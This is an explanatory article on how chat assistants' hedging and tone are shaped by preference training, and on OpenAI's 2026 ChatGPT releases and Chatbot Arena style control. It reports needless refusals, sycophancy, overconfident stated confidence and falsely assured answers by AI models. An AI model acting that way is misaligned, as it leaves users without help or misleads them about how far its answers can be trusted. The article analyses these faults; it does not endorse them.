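# Tone, hedging and user feedback in chat assistants: how style is tuned when benchmarks miss it, and what happens to stated confidence

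## What hedges and caveats are, and how a chat model learns its manner

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers written questions in ordinary prose. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Each also has a recognisable manner, which includes how long its answers usually are, how warm they sound, how often they carry warnings and how confident they seem. Developers choose that manner and keep changing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness.

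Developers make many of these changes because users complain that assistants are preachy or long-winded, so they train the model to leave out warnings. Some warnings are padding, but others are the only sign that an answer may be wrong. If training removes those too, the model will sound better but leave its readers less well informed.

### One reply, taken apart

Suppose someone with toothache asks an assistant whether they can take ibuprofen and paracetamol on the same day. The left-hand column below, read from top to bottom, is an invented reply.

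| The reply | Kind of wording | Does it show how likely a claim is to be true? |
|---|---|---|
| "Your safety comes first, so please read this carefully before taking anything." | Safety preamble | No |
| "It's completely natural to feel unsure about this." | Reassurance | No |
| "I'm not a doctor." | Disclaimer | No |
| "I can't tell you what dose to take." | Refusal | No, it makes no claim about the medicines |
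| "The two drugs work in different ways." | Plain statement | Yes, by implication |
| "Adults can definitely take both on the same day," | Booster ("definitely") | Yes, it raises the stated certainty |
| "unless a condition such as a stomach ulcer or kidney disease rules out ibuprofen." | Stated exception | No, but it changes what the claim is |
| "Together they will probably ease a toothache better than either one alone." | Hedge ("probably") | Yes, it lowers the stated certainty |

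People use "caveat" loosely for disclaimers, exceptions and hedges. It is a useful general term, but the three do different jobs. A hedge lowers the stated certainty of a claim. A disclaimer gives notice of a limit, a risk or a role, and it reads the same whether the claim beside it is well supported or doubtful. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, use the linguists' terms "weakener" for a hedge and "strengthener" for a booster. They collected 105 weakeners and 76 strengtheners from the replies of language models available in 2023.

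To sort a doubtful case, imagine that new evidence made the claim about toothache much less likely to be true. An honest writer would have to turn "probably" into "possibly". "I'm not a doctor" would stand exactly as before, and so would the preamble and the reassurance. (Reassurance can smuggle in a claim, admittedly. "You'll be fine" is a forecast, and a rather bold one.)

The stated exception is harder to classify. It gives no odds, but the sentence before it is accurate only with the exception attached. Without the words about ulcers and kidney disease, "definitely" would cover people for whom ibuprofen may be dangerous. A refusal such as "I can't tell you what dose to take" describes a policy, while "I don't know what dose is safe" would describe a state of knowledge, which could help a reader judge how far to trust the rest of the answer.

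Most readers will take a claim as confident once its hedge is deleted. When Zhou and colleagues showed people only the opening words of an answer and asked whether they would rely on it, participants relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings with a booster. Removing the caveats in the first three rows of the table shortens the reply and leaves every claim as sure as it was, but removing "probably" changes the medical content. OpenAI may have been describing claims stated more firmly than the evidence allows when it used the phrase "overly declarative phrasing" in March 2026, but it did not define the phrase.

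### How training produces a manner

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge quantity of text. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3, a fully trained assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, replies with two sentences stating that Bush was president and giving his dates in office.

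The first step is fine-tuning on example replies. Developers collect questions paired with good answers and continue training the model to predict the next token, but it now learns only from the answers. The model picks up whatever habits the answers share. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the standard recipe, used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly written by other models such as GPT-4o, so one assistant's turns of phrase can easily pass into another.

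Imitation is a limited way to teach tone, because an example shows one acceptable reply but not why it is better than a slightly different one, and tone is mostly a matter of slight differences. Few people could write down how much warmth they want in an answer about toothache, but nearly everyone can choose between two answers.

That is the idea behind the reward model. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better. Developers then take a language model, usually the one they have just fine-tuned, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and adjust it until the preferred replies tend to get the higher numbers. The rule that connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

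P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B. Suppose A is the toothache answer without "probably" and scores 2, while B is the same answer with "probably" and scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The reward model predicts that about 73 in 100 annotators will choose the unhedged version. Equal scores would give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 would give about 95. Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1, and a single score doesn't show whether a reply is good.

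Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. That is −ln(0.73), about 0.31, if the annotator chose the unhedged A, and −ln(0.27), about 1.31, if the annotator chose the hedged B. The larger loss leads to a larger correction to the scores. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores approach the values that best fit the annotators' habits.

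The label on each pair records which response the annotator chose, but not why. The annotator may have checked the pharmacology, or may have chosen A because it sounded more competent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, says the score stands for "whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using". If annotators cannot check a claim and go by its tone, the reward model learns tone, and nothing in the formula will show that this has happened.

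The last step in the classic recipe is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The assistant writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. A single score usually covers the whole reply, unlike in fine-tuning, which corrects the model word by word. If a reply scores well because its explanation is correct, and it also happens to lack a hedge, training makes both features more likely.

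Left to itself, this process would chase the score into absurdity, with repeated phrases or sudden switches of language that happen to please the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In outline the assistant maximises

average score − β × drift

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In words, the penalty makes it expensive for the assistant to give often a reply that the starting model would hardly ever have given. The number β sets the price. A high β keeps the assistant close to where it began and a low one lets it go after reward.

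Lambert shows that, at the optimum, training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(score/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. This gives a rough idea of the effect on hedging. If the two toothache answers are the only possible replies, the starting model includes "probably" half the time, and the unhedged version scores one point higher, then with β at 1 the trained assistant drops the hedge 73% of the time, which matches the annotators. With β at 0.5 it drops the hedge 88% of the time, and with β at 0.2, 99.3%, even though about a quarter of annotators did not share that preference. These figures are not a forecast, because real replies differ in hundreds of ways at once and real training stops short of the optimum, but they show how optimisation can turn a mild preference into a nearly fixed habit. The penalty does not specifically protect useful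 hedges, because it measures distance from the starting model without considering whether the lost words were padding or information.

Training can make a chat model too cautious as well as too bold. Lambert's list of the signs of overdone training in early chat models includes stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", uninformative hedging, over-apologising and needless refusals. Elsewhere he describes long, confident-sounding replies that score well without helping anyone. Which habits a model learns depends on what the raters rewarded and what they were told to reward. In one of his examples, a user asks how to kill a Linux process, which only means stopping a running program, and the assistant declines to explain how to harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Lambert is reluctant to blame the training method for such behaviour. He attributes much of the problem to the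 developers' guidelines for the data and the standing instructions given to the deployed model.

Training has grown more elaborate since 2022. Leading assistants now go through many rounds, and some of the reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code instead of relying on a reward model's score. Developers also combine several signals. OpenAI's considerations include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them, and it says the relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style, while verifiable rewards raise performance where answers can be checked. Many developers also use the same methods for what he calls character training, which instils particular traits or removes pet phrases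 such as "Certainly".

### Benchmarks and A/B tests

To find out whether a new version is better, developers have two main instruments, and they pick up different things.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking. MMLU, a long-established benchmark, consists of four-way multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Anyone can use it to compare two models, because the questions and correct answers stay the same. But only the chosen letter is marked, so the test measures almost nothing about manner. An assistant gets the same mark for "definitely B", "probably B", or B after three sentences of advice to consult a professional. OpenAI says that its own offline evaluations cover chat performance and personality as well as mathematics and coding. Still, Lambert notes that the small personality changes companies make are often difficult to measure on the usual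 benchmarks.

An A/B test is a live trial in which randomly chosen users get a new version while the others keep the old one. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before a release and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Because users are assigned at random, a difference in these figures that is too large to be luck reflects the change in the model. Users ask their own questions, so the trial captures the full effect of tone, but there is no answer key to check the replies against. If people give more thumbs-up to the version without "probably", the trial cannot show whether the toothache advice was right, or whether the people who followed it later wished they had been warned.

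OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each candidate model before launch, which it informally calls "vibe checks". These checks can catch odd behaviour that no metric measures, but they depend on a few people's judgement.

### Calibration, in numbers

Neither instrument, in its usual form, measures calibration, which is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often its claims are true.

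Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%. If 90 are right, the assistant is perfectly calibrated at that level. If 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets out the formal condition for perfect calibration, which is that for every value of c, a fraction c of the answers given with confidence c should be correct.

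Calibration has to hold for every value of confidence because errors at different values can cancel in an average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, reports a simple calibration gap, which is the average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers. Suppose an assistant gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and 50 at 50%, and gets 35 right in each group. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the gap is zero, even though it was 20 points overconfident in one group and 20 points underconfident in the other. Expected calibration error avoids this by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the size of each group's gap, regardless of direction. For this assistant, it is 20 points.

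Good calibration alone doesn't help users decide which answers to double-check. An assistant that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70% sure" to every answer has a calibration error of zero, but users can't tell from its statements which answers are more likely to be wrong. Telling right answers from wrong ones is a separate ability, called discrimination, and researchers often use scoring rules that reward both. Greater knowledge doesn't guarantee good calibration either, and the most accurate model in *ConfidenceBench* was not the best calibrated.

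Current models' stated confidence can be far from their actual accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering by models from six developers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 out of 100 and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried, so a gap as large as Sol's is not inevitable. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues found a much larger gap in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026). They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, and the observed rate was 10.3%. Part of that gap probably comes from the selection, because a model that picks the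 problems it is most confident about will tend to pick the ones whose difficulty it has most underestimated.

### Calibration in words, and faithfulness

Assistants seldom give percentages. They write "probably", so their calibration depends on how readers interpret the word. If readers take it to mean roughly 75%, but only half of the claims described as probable are true, the word is about 25 points too strong. Zhou and colleagues define linguistic calibration as how well a model's hedges and boosters, as users perceive them, match its accuracy. They asked nine models from 2023, all long superseded, to answer MMLU questions and signal their certainty. Answers with a booster, such as "I'm certain", were right 53% of the time and answers with a hedge 32%, where guessing would give 25%. Boosted answers were therefore more accurate than hedged ones, but still wrong nearly half the time.

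Two readers may understand a word like "likely" quite differently, so assigning it a single number is a simplification. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore represents the confidence a phrase conveys as a spread of values between 0 and 1.

Researchers can also check whether a model's wording matches its internal uncertainty, regardless of whether the claim is true. They usually call this match faithfulness. They cannot measure the uncertainty directly, so they commonly estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often the new answers don't contradict the original claim. A model counts as confident of a date if it gives that date in all 20 of 20 answers, but not if it gives it in only 11.

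*MetaFaith* (2025) scores how closely a reply's wording matches the model's internal confidence. It splits the reply into claims, rates how decisively each is worded on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes the difference between that rating and the model's estimated confidence in the claim. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average difference. Its example is the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". Suppose the model never wavers on the first claim and gives 1961 in 18 of 20 fresh answers, a confidence of 0.9, and that readers rate "possibly" at 0.4. The differences are 0 and 0.5, so the score is 0.75. The date is correct, but the hedge is unfaithful because it understates the model's internal confidence. Faithful wording can also convey misplaced confidence. A model that gives the same false answer every time and introduces it with "definitely" is perfectly faithful but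 badly calibrated.

A model might use hedges such as "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, in which case a reader could learn what each one means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences that contained it, then checked how closely that average matched its confidence when it used the hedge on further questions. Within one set, the match was fairly good, with an error of 0.11 for GPT-5 on a 0-to-1 scale. On a different set, the error grew to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges clustered in a narrow band of confidence, and their ranking by confidence changed a good deal from one set to another.

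Most of the other models kept their hedges in roughly the same order of confidence across tasks, but Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. When they excluded unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell for most models, from 0.88 to 0.27 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In this experiment, much of the stable information was in whether a model hedged at all, and comparatively little was in which hedge it chose, so training that removes hedges wholesale would remove the more dependable part of the signal. The models had been instructed to use a marker when uncertain, so ordinary conversation may look different.

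## GPT-5.3 Instant and the ChatGPT releases that followed it

In March 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's most-used model, GPT-5.2 Instant, with GPT-5.3 Instant, which it promised would give fewer caveats. It also published enough information to allow a partial check on which caveats were removed. OpenAI's "Instant" models are its fast ones, which do little or no lengthy reasoning before they answer. Many users found GPT-5.2 Instant condescending. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, Reddit users who asked for plain information felt "infantilized" because ChatGPT treated them as if they were in a panic, and some cancelled their subscriptions. The phrases that annoyed them included "take a breath" and "stop spiraling". It is hard to tell how common the complaint was, since people who are content with a chatbot's tone rarely post about it.

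OpenAI tried smaller changes first. According to its *Model Release Notes*, on 22 January it rewrote part of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone. On 10 February it updated the model's style again, saying users should expect replies "more measured and grounded in tone", with the most important information nearer the top. OpenAI gave no figures for either change.

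OpenAI released the replacement on 3 March. In its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), it gave tone, relevance and conversational flow as its reasons for the release, calling them "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks". It promised fewer needless refusals, fewer caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing", and said that the model directly reflected user feedback. TechRadar's *‘We heard your feedback loud and clear’* quotes OpenAI's shorter version on X, that "5.3 Instant reduces the cringe".

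OpenAI did not explain how it used the feedback in training. It might have trained a new reward model, rewritten its example replies or changed the guidelines for its annotators, and each of these could affect hedging differently. The method matters because OpenAI's use of feedback had already helped make a GPT-4o update sycophantic, and the company had to roll that update back in April 2025.

### The published pairs

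OpenAI illustrated the release with pairs of replies to the same prompt, one from each model. Three of the prompts are requests for information or advice.

In one example, a user wants help with the trajectory calculations for "a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT-5.2 Instant offers to help with the physics but refuses any calculation aimed at hitting a real target at long range. It lists five kinds of safe help and gives the textbook formulas for a projectile without air resistance, warning that they become "very wrong" at long distances because of drag. Then it asks whether the question concerns a game, a story, physics or real archery, and promises "a safe version" whichever it is. GPT-5.3 Instant agrees to help, asks about the bow, the distance and the wind, and works an example. It calculates that an arrow leaving the bow at 91 metres per second would fly about 845 metres without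 air resistance, while real arrows typically reach 200 to 350 metres.

The refusal has gone, along with the menu of safe help and the question about the user's purpose. The one caveat that bears on the truth of the answer has survived, and it is more useful than before, because "very wrong" has become a pair of numbers. (The new reply then offers to model a shot of 500 metres to a kilometre, without mentioning that its own figures put such a shot out of reach. A blunter caveat would have helped there.)

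The baseball pair is about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 off-season and its importance for the sport. GPT-5.2 Instant answers with Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which dates from the previous off-season. This wrong answer needed a hedge but had none, so the new model had no hedge to drop. GPT-5.3 Instant answers with Kyle Tucker's four-year, $240 million contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers, which OpenAI calls the correct identification. But its reply opens with a booster, calling the signing "the clear answer" in both scale and long-term importance. The contract's size is easy to check, though its long-term importance was still a forecast in March 2026. The booster is also an odd choice for a release in which OpenAI promised less declarative phrasing.

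In the last of the three, a user asks "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant's reply begins by reassuring the user that they are not broken and that it isn't just them. GPT-5.3 Instant's reply begins with the claim that a lot of people struggle with dating there, and that it's "not usually because there's something wrong with them". This keeps the reassurance but turns it into a general claim about other people, hedged with "usually", and the reply repeats it near the end as "Not a personal failure". OpenAI's caption nevertheless praises the new reply for jumping straight into the answer.

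Some claims about the city are softer too. The old reply has the heading "The Gender Imbalance Is Real", while the new one lists "patterns people report". The new reply isn't shorter, though, with nine numbered headings instead of six. It also describes what the user tends to want from relationships and refers to their upcoming move to New York, though neither is in the prompt. The model presumably drew on earlier chats, but a reader can't check that, and OpenAI complained in the same post that GPT-5.2 Instant made unwarranted assumptions about users.

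The three pairs show the removal of a refusal, a safety preamble and the most direct form of a reassurance, but none shows the removal of a hedge about whether a claim is true. Stated confidence rose in the baseball pair and fell in the dating pair.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI chose the pairs to advertise the release, so it was unlikely to pick one in which the new model dropped a "probably" that readers needed. Each prompt also has only one reply per model, and the same model may word its answer quite differently next time. The pairs also show a habit that OpenAI soon tried to reduce. GPT-5.3 Instant closes both the baseball and the dating replies with an offer that begins "If you want". On 16 March, thirteen days after the release, OpenAI issued an update to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", and the first phrase it listed was "If you want…".

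### Fewer caveats and fewer declarations

In one sentence, OpenAI promised to cut both caveats and overly declarative phrasing. Cutting caveats makes a model sound more confident, but cutting announcements such as "the clear answer" makes it sound less confident.

OpenAI may never have had factual claims in mind. The closest its announcement comes to an explanation is a promise to cut back on "unnecessary proclamations" and phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." These are commands and verdicts addressed to the user, and a model could stop using them without becoming more careful about factual claims, such as those about baseball.

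If the update did reduce both hedges and boosters, the effects on stated confidence probably wouldn't cancel. In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, a model hedges 30, states 50 plainly and boosts 20, and readers take these as 60%, 90% and 95% certain. If the claims prove true at exactly those rates, the wording is perfectly calibrated and 82 of the claims are true. An update then turns half of the hedged claims and half of the boosted ones into plain statements. The number of true claims is still 82, but average stated confidence rises from 82% to 86%, because losing a hedge raises a claim's stated confidence by 30 points, while losing a booster lowers it by only 5.

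The most serious effect is also not visible in the average. Fifteen claims have lost their hedge, and six of them are false, but all fifteen are now worded the same way as 60 much safer claims. The figures are invented, but the imbalance is probably real. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain openings about as often as on boosted ones, so removing a booster does little to make readers more careful.

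### The accuracy figures

OpenAI did measure factual accuracy. It ran two internal tests, one on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, where mistakes are costly, and one on past conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It reported these reductions in hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact:

| Test | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
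| Higher-stakes questions | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| Conversations flagged by users | 22.5% | 9.6% |

These are relative changes, compared with "prior models", and OpenAI gave no absolute rates. A reduction of 26.8% would leave 7.3% of claims false if the older model's rate was 10%, and 29.3% if it was 40%. A user deciding whether to check an answer would want to know the absolute rate.

The announcement also doesn't specify whether the rate is the share of claims that are false or the share of replies that contain a false claim. The difference matters when a release changes how much a model writes. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false and the errors fall at random. A reply with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, while a reply with 14 claims has a 51% chance. The model could cut its share of faulty replies by a fifth just by making fewer claims. OpenAI reported both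 measures for later releases, which largely solves this problem.

A model can make fewer errors and still become less well calibrated. Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, while the confidence that readers take from the wording rises from 85% to 95%. Overconfidence has then doubled, from 5 points to 10. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* raises the similar worry that, as hallucinations become rarer in a later release, people may trust its answers more, including the wrong ones.

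### How flagged conversations become a test

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing, described the flagged-error test more fully. OpenAI builds the test set from conversations in which users flagged an earlier model's reply as factually wrong, after removing identifying details. A newer model answers the same prompts, and a separate grading model with web access checks the answers for factual errors. OpenAI reports the percentage of claims with an error and the percentage of replies with at least one.

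Such a set is attractive because people really asked these questions, and each one caused trouble for somebody. OpenAI acknowledges that the set represents historically error-prone cases rather than ordinary traffic. But the way conversations get into the set affects the comparison between models as well as the overall error rate.

Part of the effect is luck, because a model that gets a question wrong today may get it right tomorrow. If a developer compared new answers with the original flagged ones, even an unchanged model would seem to have improved. Running the old model again on the same prompts corrects for this. OpenAI seems to do so, since it says its comparison values come from the latest versions of earlier models.

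Running the old model again doesn't help if the set consists of that model's particular weaknesses. For example, two models, A and B, might each fail on 10 topics out of 100, with four in common. If the developer builds a test from the failures that A's users flag, A fails on all ten topics and B on only four, so B seems to make 60% fewer errors, although the two are equally accurate overall. If the developer had collected B's failures instead, A would have seemed better by the same margin. How far this inflates OpenAI's figures depends on which models the flags came from, and OpenAI says only that they were prior ones. It can't have inflated all of them very much, because the smallest improvement in the March announcement, 9.6%, came from this set.

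For stated confidence, a more serious limitation is that users can only flag errors they notice. Suppose a model makes 1,000 false claims, half of them glaring and half plausible, and users report 10% of the glaring ones and 1% of the plausible ones. The test set then holds 50 glaring errors and 5 plausible ones. An update that fixed every glaring error and no plausible ones would appear to cut errors by 91%, when it actually cut them by 50%. Confident wording probably makes the imbalance worse because it gives readers less reason to check, and the test would then be least sensitive to the errors that such wording hides best.

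OpenAI's description doesn't make clear whether the grader counts a false claim introduced by "probably" as a full error. The set covers only factual mistakes. OpenAI reported no equivalent for replies that users had found preachy, though it could use the same method by collecting those conversations, running them on the new model and having people count the preachy replies.

### What the system card measured

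OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) contains no scores for tone or calibration. The closest measure it includes is HealthBench, which scores replies in 5,000 realistic health conversations against criteria specific to each conversation. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 54.1%, which OpenAI called slightly worse than GPT-5.2 Instant's 55.4%. The two models' replies were almost the same length.

The breakdown is more interesting than the total. OpenAI listed the changes of more than two points on what it calls consensus criteria:

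- better at asking for context when important information was missing, up 4.4 points
- better hedging where the uncertainty was irreducible, up 4.0 points
- worse at considering local healthcare circumstances when their relevance wasn't obvious, down 5.5 points
- worse at seeking context before a referral, down 10.1 points

The hedging result is the best evidence in the release that the new model hadn't simply dropped its hedges. However, it comes from a few criteria in one field, and OpenAI gave no margin of error. It also doesn't measure calibration, because a reply can get credit for expressing doubt in the right place whether or not the things it calls probable turn out to be true as often as that implies.

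The drop on referrals presumably means that the model more often referred people to a professional, or failed to, without first asking for the information it needed. "See a doctor" is probably the most familiar caveat in medical advice, so a release with fewer unnecessary caveats ought to have become better at judging when this one is necessary. On this measure, it seems to have become worse.

In May OpenAI scored both models again with an updated version of the test and a correction for length. Longer replies have more chances to meet the marking criteria, so OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies:

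adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5.3 Instant had a raw score of 47.9, with replies averaging 1,724 characters. Correcting for length raised its score by about 1.7 points, to 49.6. GPT-5.2 Instant had a raw score of 51.5, with replies averaging 2,145 characters, and the correction lowered its score by about 0.9 points, to 50.6. The gap between them shrank from 3.6 points to 1.0, which suggests that most of the raw difference came from length.

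GPT-5.3 Instant's average reply on HealthBench fell from 2,140 characters in the March card to 1,724 in May, a drop of about a fifth, while GPT-5.2 Instant's hardly changed. OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model, so it most likely shortened GPT-5.3 Instant's replies in the meantime without announcing it, although the new version of the test may account for some of the difference.

OpenAI claims in its announcement that GPT-5.3 Instant significantly reduces unnecessary refusals, but the card doesn't measure them. It does measure the opposite fault, using the share of replies to deliberately difficult prompts that stay within OpenAI's content rules. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on this measure, on average, than its predecessor. In the May card, which has figures for both models, the share of acceptable replies falls from 93.6% to 88.4% on self-harm and from 94.0% to 85.7% on disallowed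 sexual content. Refusing less often could produce this pattern, but OpenAI did not name a cause, and it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm in its live trials.

### The later releases

OpenAI kept revising its chat models through the year, with an update to GPT-6 Luna as late as 29 October, according to its *Deployment safety*. It described the style of each release in words, but the measurements it published were of other things, with the partial exception of length.

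| Date in 2026 | Release | How OpenAI described the style | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer refusals, caveats and proclamations | Factual errors, health advice, reply length in health conversations |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant update | Fewer teasers at the end of replies | No figures in the release notes |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Tighter, with fewer emojis and follow-up questions | Factual errors, health advice, reply length in health conversations |
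| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant update | Easier to read, better paced, fewer bullet points | No figures in the release notes |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna updates | More focused answers | Factual errors, health advice, reply length in health conversations |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the announcement of the May release, compares two replies about how to tell a co-worker to "quit yapping". The caption gives GPT-5.5 Instant's reductions as 30.2% in words and 29.2% in lines. These figures look like a general measurement of style, which would make the release an exception, but they describe only this pair of replies. The older reply has 24 lines and the newer one 17, which is 29.2% fewer. Chowdhry's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Instant As New Default Model* reprinted the caption without the replies and attributed it to an "Internal Evaluation Summary", which made a word count of one answer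 look like a property of the model.

In the averages that OpenAI did publish, however, replies got longer. GPT-5.5 Instant's replies were about 11% longer than GPT-5.3 Instant's on HealthBench, and 21% longer on a companion test of questions from clinicians. Both may be true, since a model can be brief about co-workers and thorough about medicine. Axios quotes OpenAI's claim that the new model "matches the scale of the task".

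The co-worker pair also shows what a shorter reply can lose. The new reply still hedges, beginning "You probably don't want to say", but it omits the old reply's section on what not to do, including the advice that hints "usually don't work on chatty people". OpenAI concedes in its caption that the older reply was more complete. The model dropped a claim together with its hedge, so the remaining advice sounds no surer than before, but there is less of it.

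Another pair of responses from the same announcement is more worrying. A user sends a picture of some algebra and asks "look okay?". GPT-5.3 Instant calls the work "clean and correct", and GPT-5.5 Instant also calls it correct, but halfway through their replies both find that the user's solution, x = 3, fails in the original equation. GPT-5.3 Instant then wrongly concludes that there is no real solution. GPT-5.5 Instant goes back, finds the mistake in the algebra and arrives at the right answer, (3 + √33)/2. OpenAI presents this as an example of greater accuracy.

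The final answer is better, but the opening line is as confident and as false as before, and a student in a hurry might read no further. Scoring only the final answer would show a clear improvement but would not detect the false assurance.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI then released an update on 28 May that addressed readability and pacing, and another in June. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's free GPT-5.5 model makes ChatGPT better at understanding context*, describes the June update as an improvement in handling context and complex questions, which is more a matter of competence than tone.

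In August OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had begun rolling out to paying ChatGPT users on 9 July, and made the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) promised more reliable facts and more focused answers. According to DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, OpenAI also said that Sol would correct users when simply agreeing would not be useful. That would make Sol less sycophantic, and a developer could test the claim by giving the model false statements and counting how often it objects.

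OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets of prompts, including the user-flagged one. Luna's were over 60% lower on high-stakes prompts and about 30% lower on the rest. On HealthBench, Sol's replies were 21% shorter than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, yet its score rose from 50.9 to 52.1 even before the correction for length. This is the best evidence in the series that OpenAI can shorten replies without losing substance, at least in health conversations.

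It still doesn't show whether the remaining sentences express the right amount of doubt. The outside audit found GPT-5.6 Sol overconfident, but it may not have used the August version, and it measured numerical confidence on test questions rather than the wording of ordinary chats.

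## Chatbot Arena: separating style from substance in user votes

Chatbot Arena is the best-known public attempt outside OpenAI to measure what people like in a chat assistant. A visitor to the website types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. According to Arena's own history, the site began as a PhD experiment at UC Berkeley. It later took the name LMArena and is now called Arena. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, calls it the "go-to place for vibes-based evaluation" and notes that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

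According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns votes into scores with the same Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models, but gives each assistant a single score for everything it writes. That score is the value that best explains how often the assistant wins and against which opponents.

### What a vote mixes together

An answer key can't specify how warm a reply about toothache should be, because the same person may want a brisk answer at work and a gentler one at three in the morning. Users also disagree with one another, and an active user's own ranking of the models can differ greatly from the site's average.

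Some qualities of tone show up only over several turns. An opening like "Great question!" is pleasant the first time but grating by the tenth reply. Chatbot Arena picks a new pair of models after every vote, even within one chat, so a visitor who votes on each reply never finds out how one model's tone comes across over a long conversation.

The votes also don't record why users preferred one response to another. In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top of the site, well above where most people would have put it on ability. The Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked for an explanation in its battles with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, and Claude refused slightly too many requests. Claude lost votes for both reasons, but the data doesn't distinguish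 votes for GPT-4o-mini's formatting from votes against a needless refusal that left the user without an answer.

### Style control, step by step

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group then running the site, introduced a statistical correction called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, which starts by counting four features of each answer: its length in tokens, its headings, its lists and its pieces of bold text. For each battle and each feature, it then calculates a proportional difference:

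z = (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

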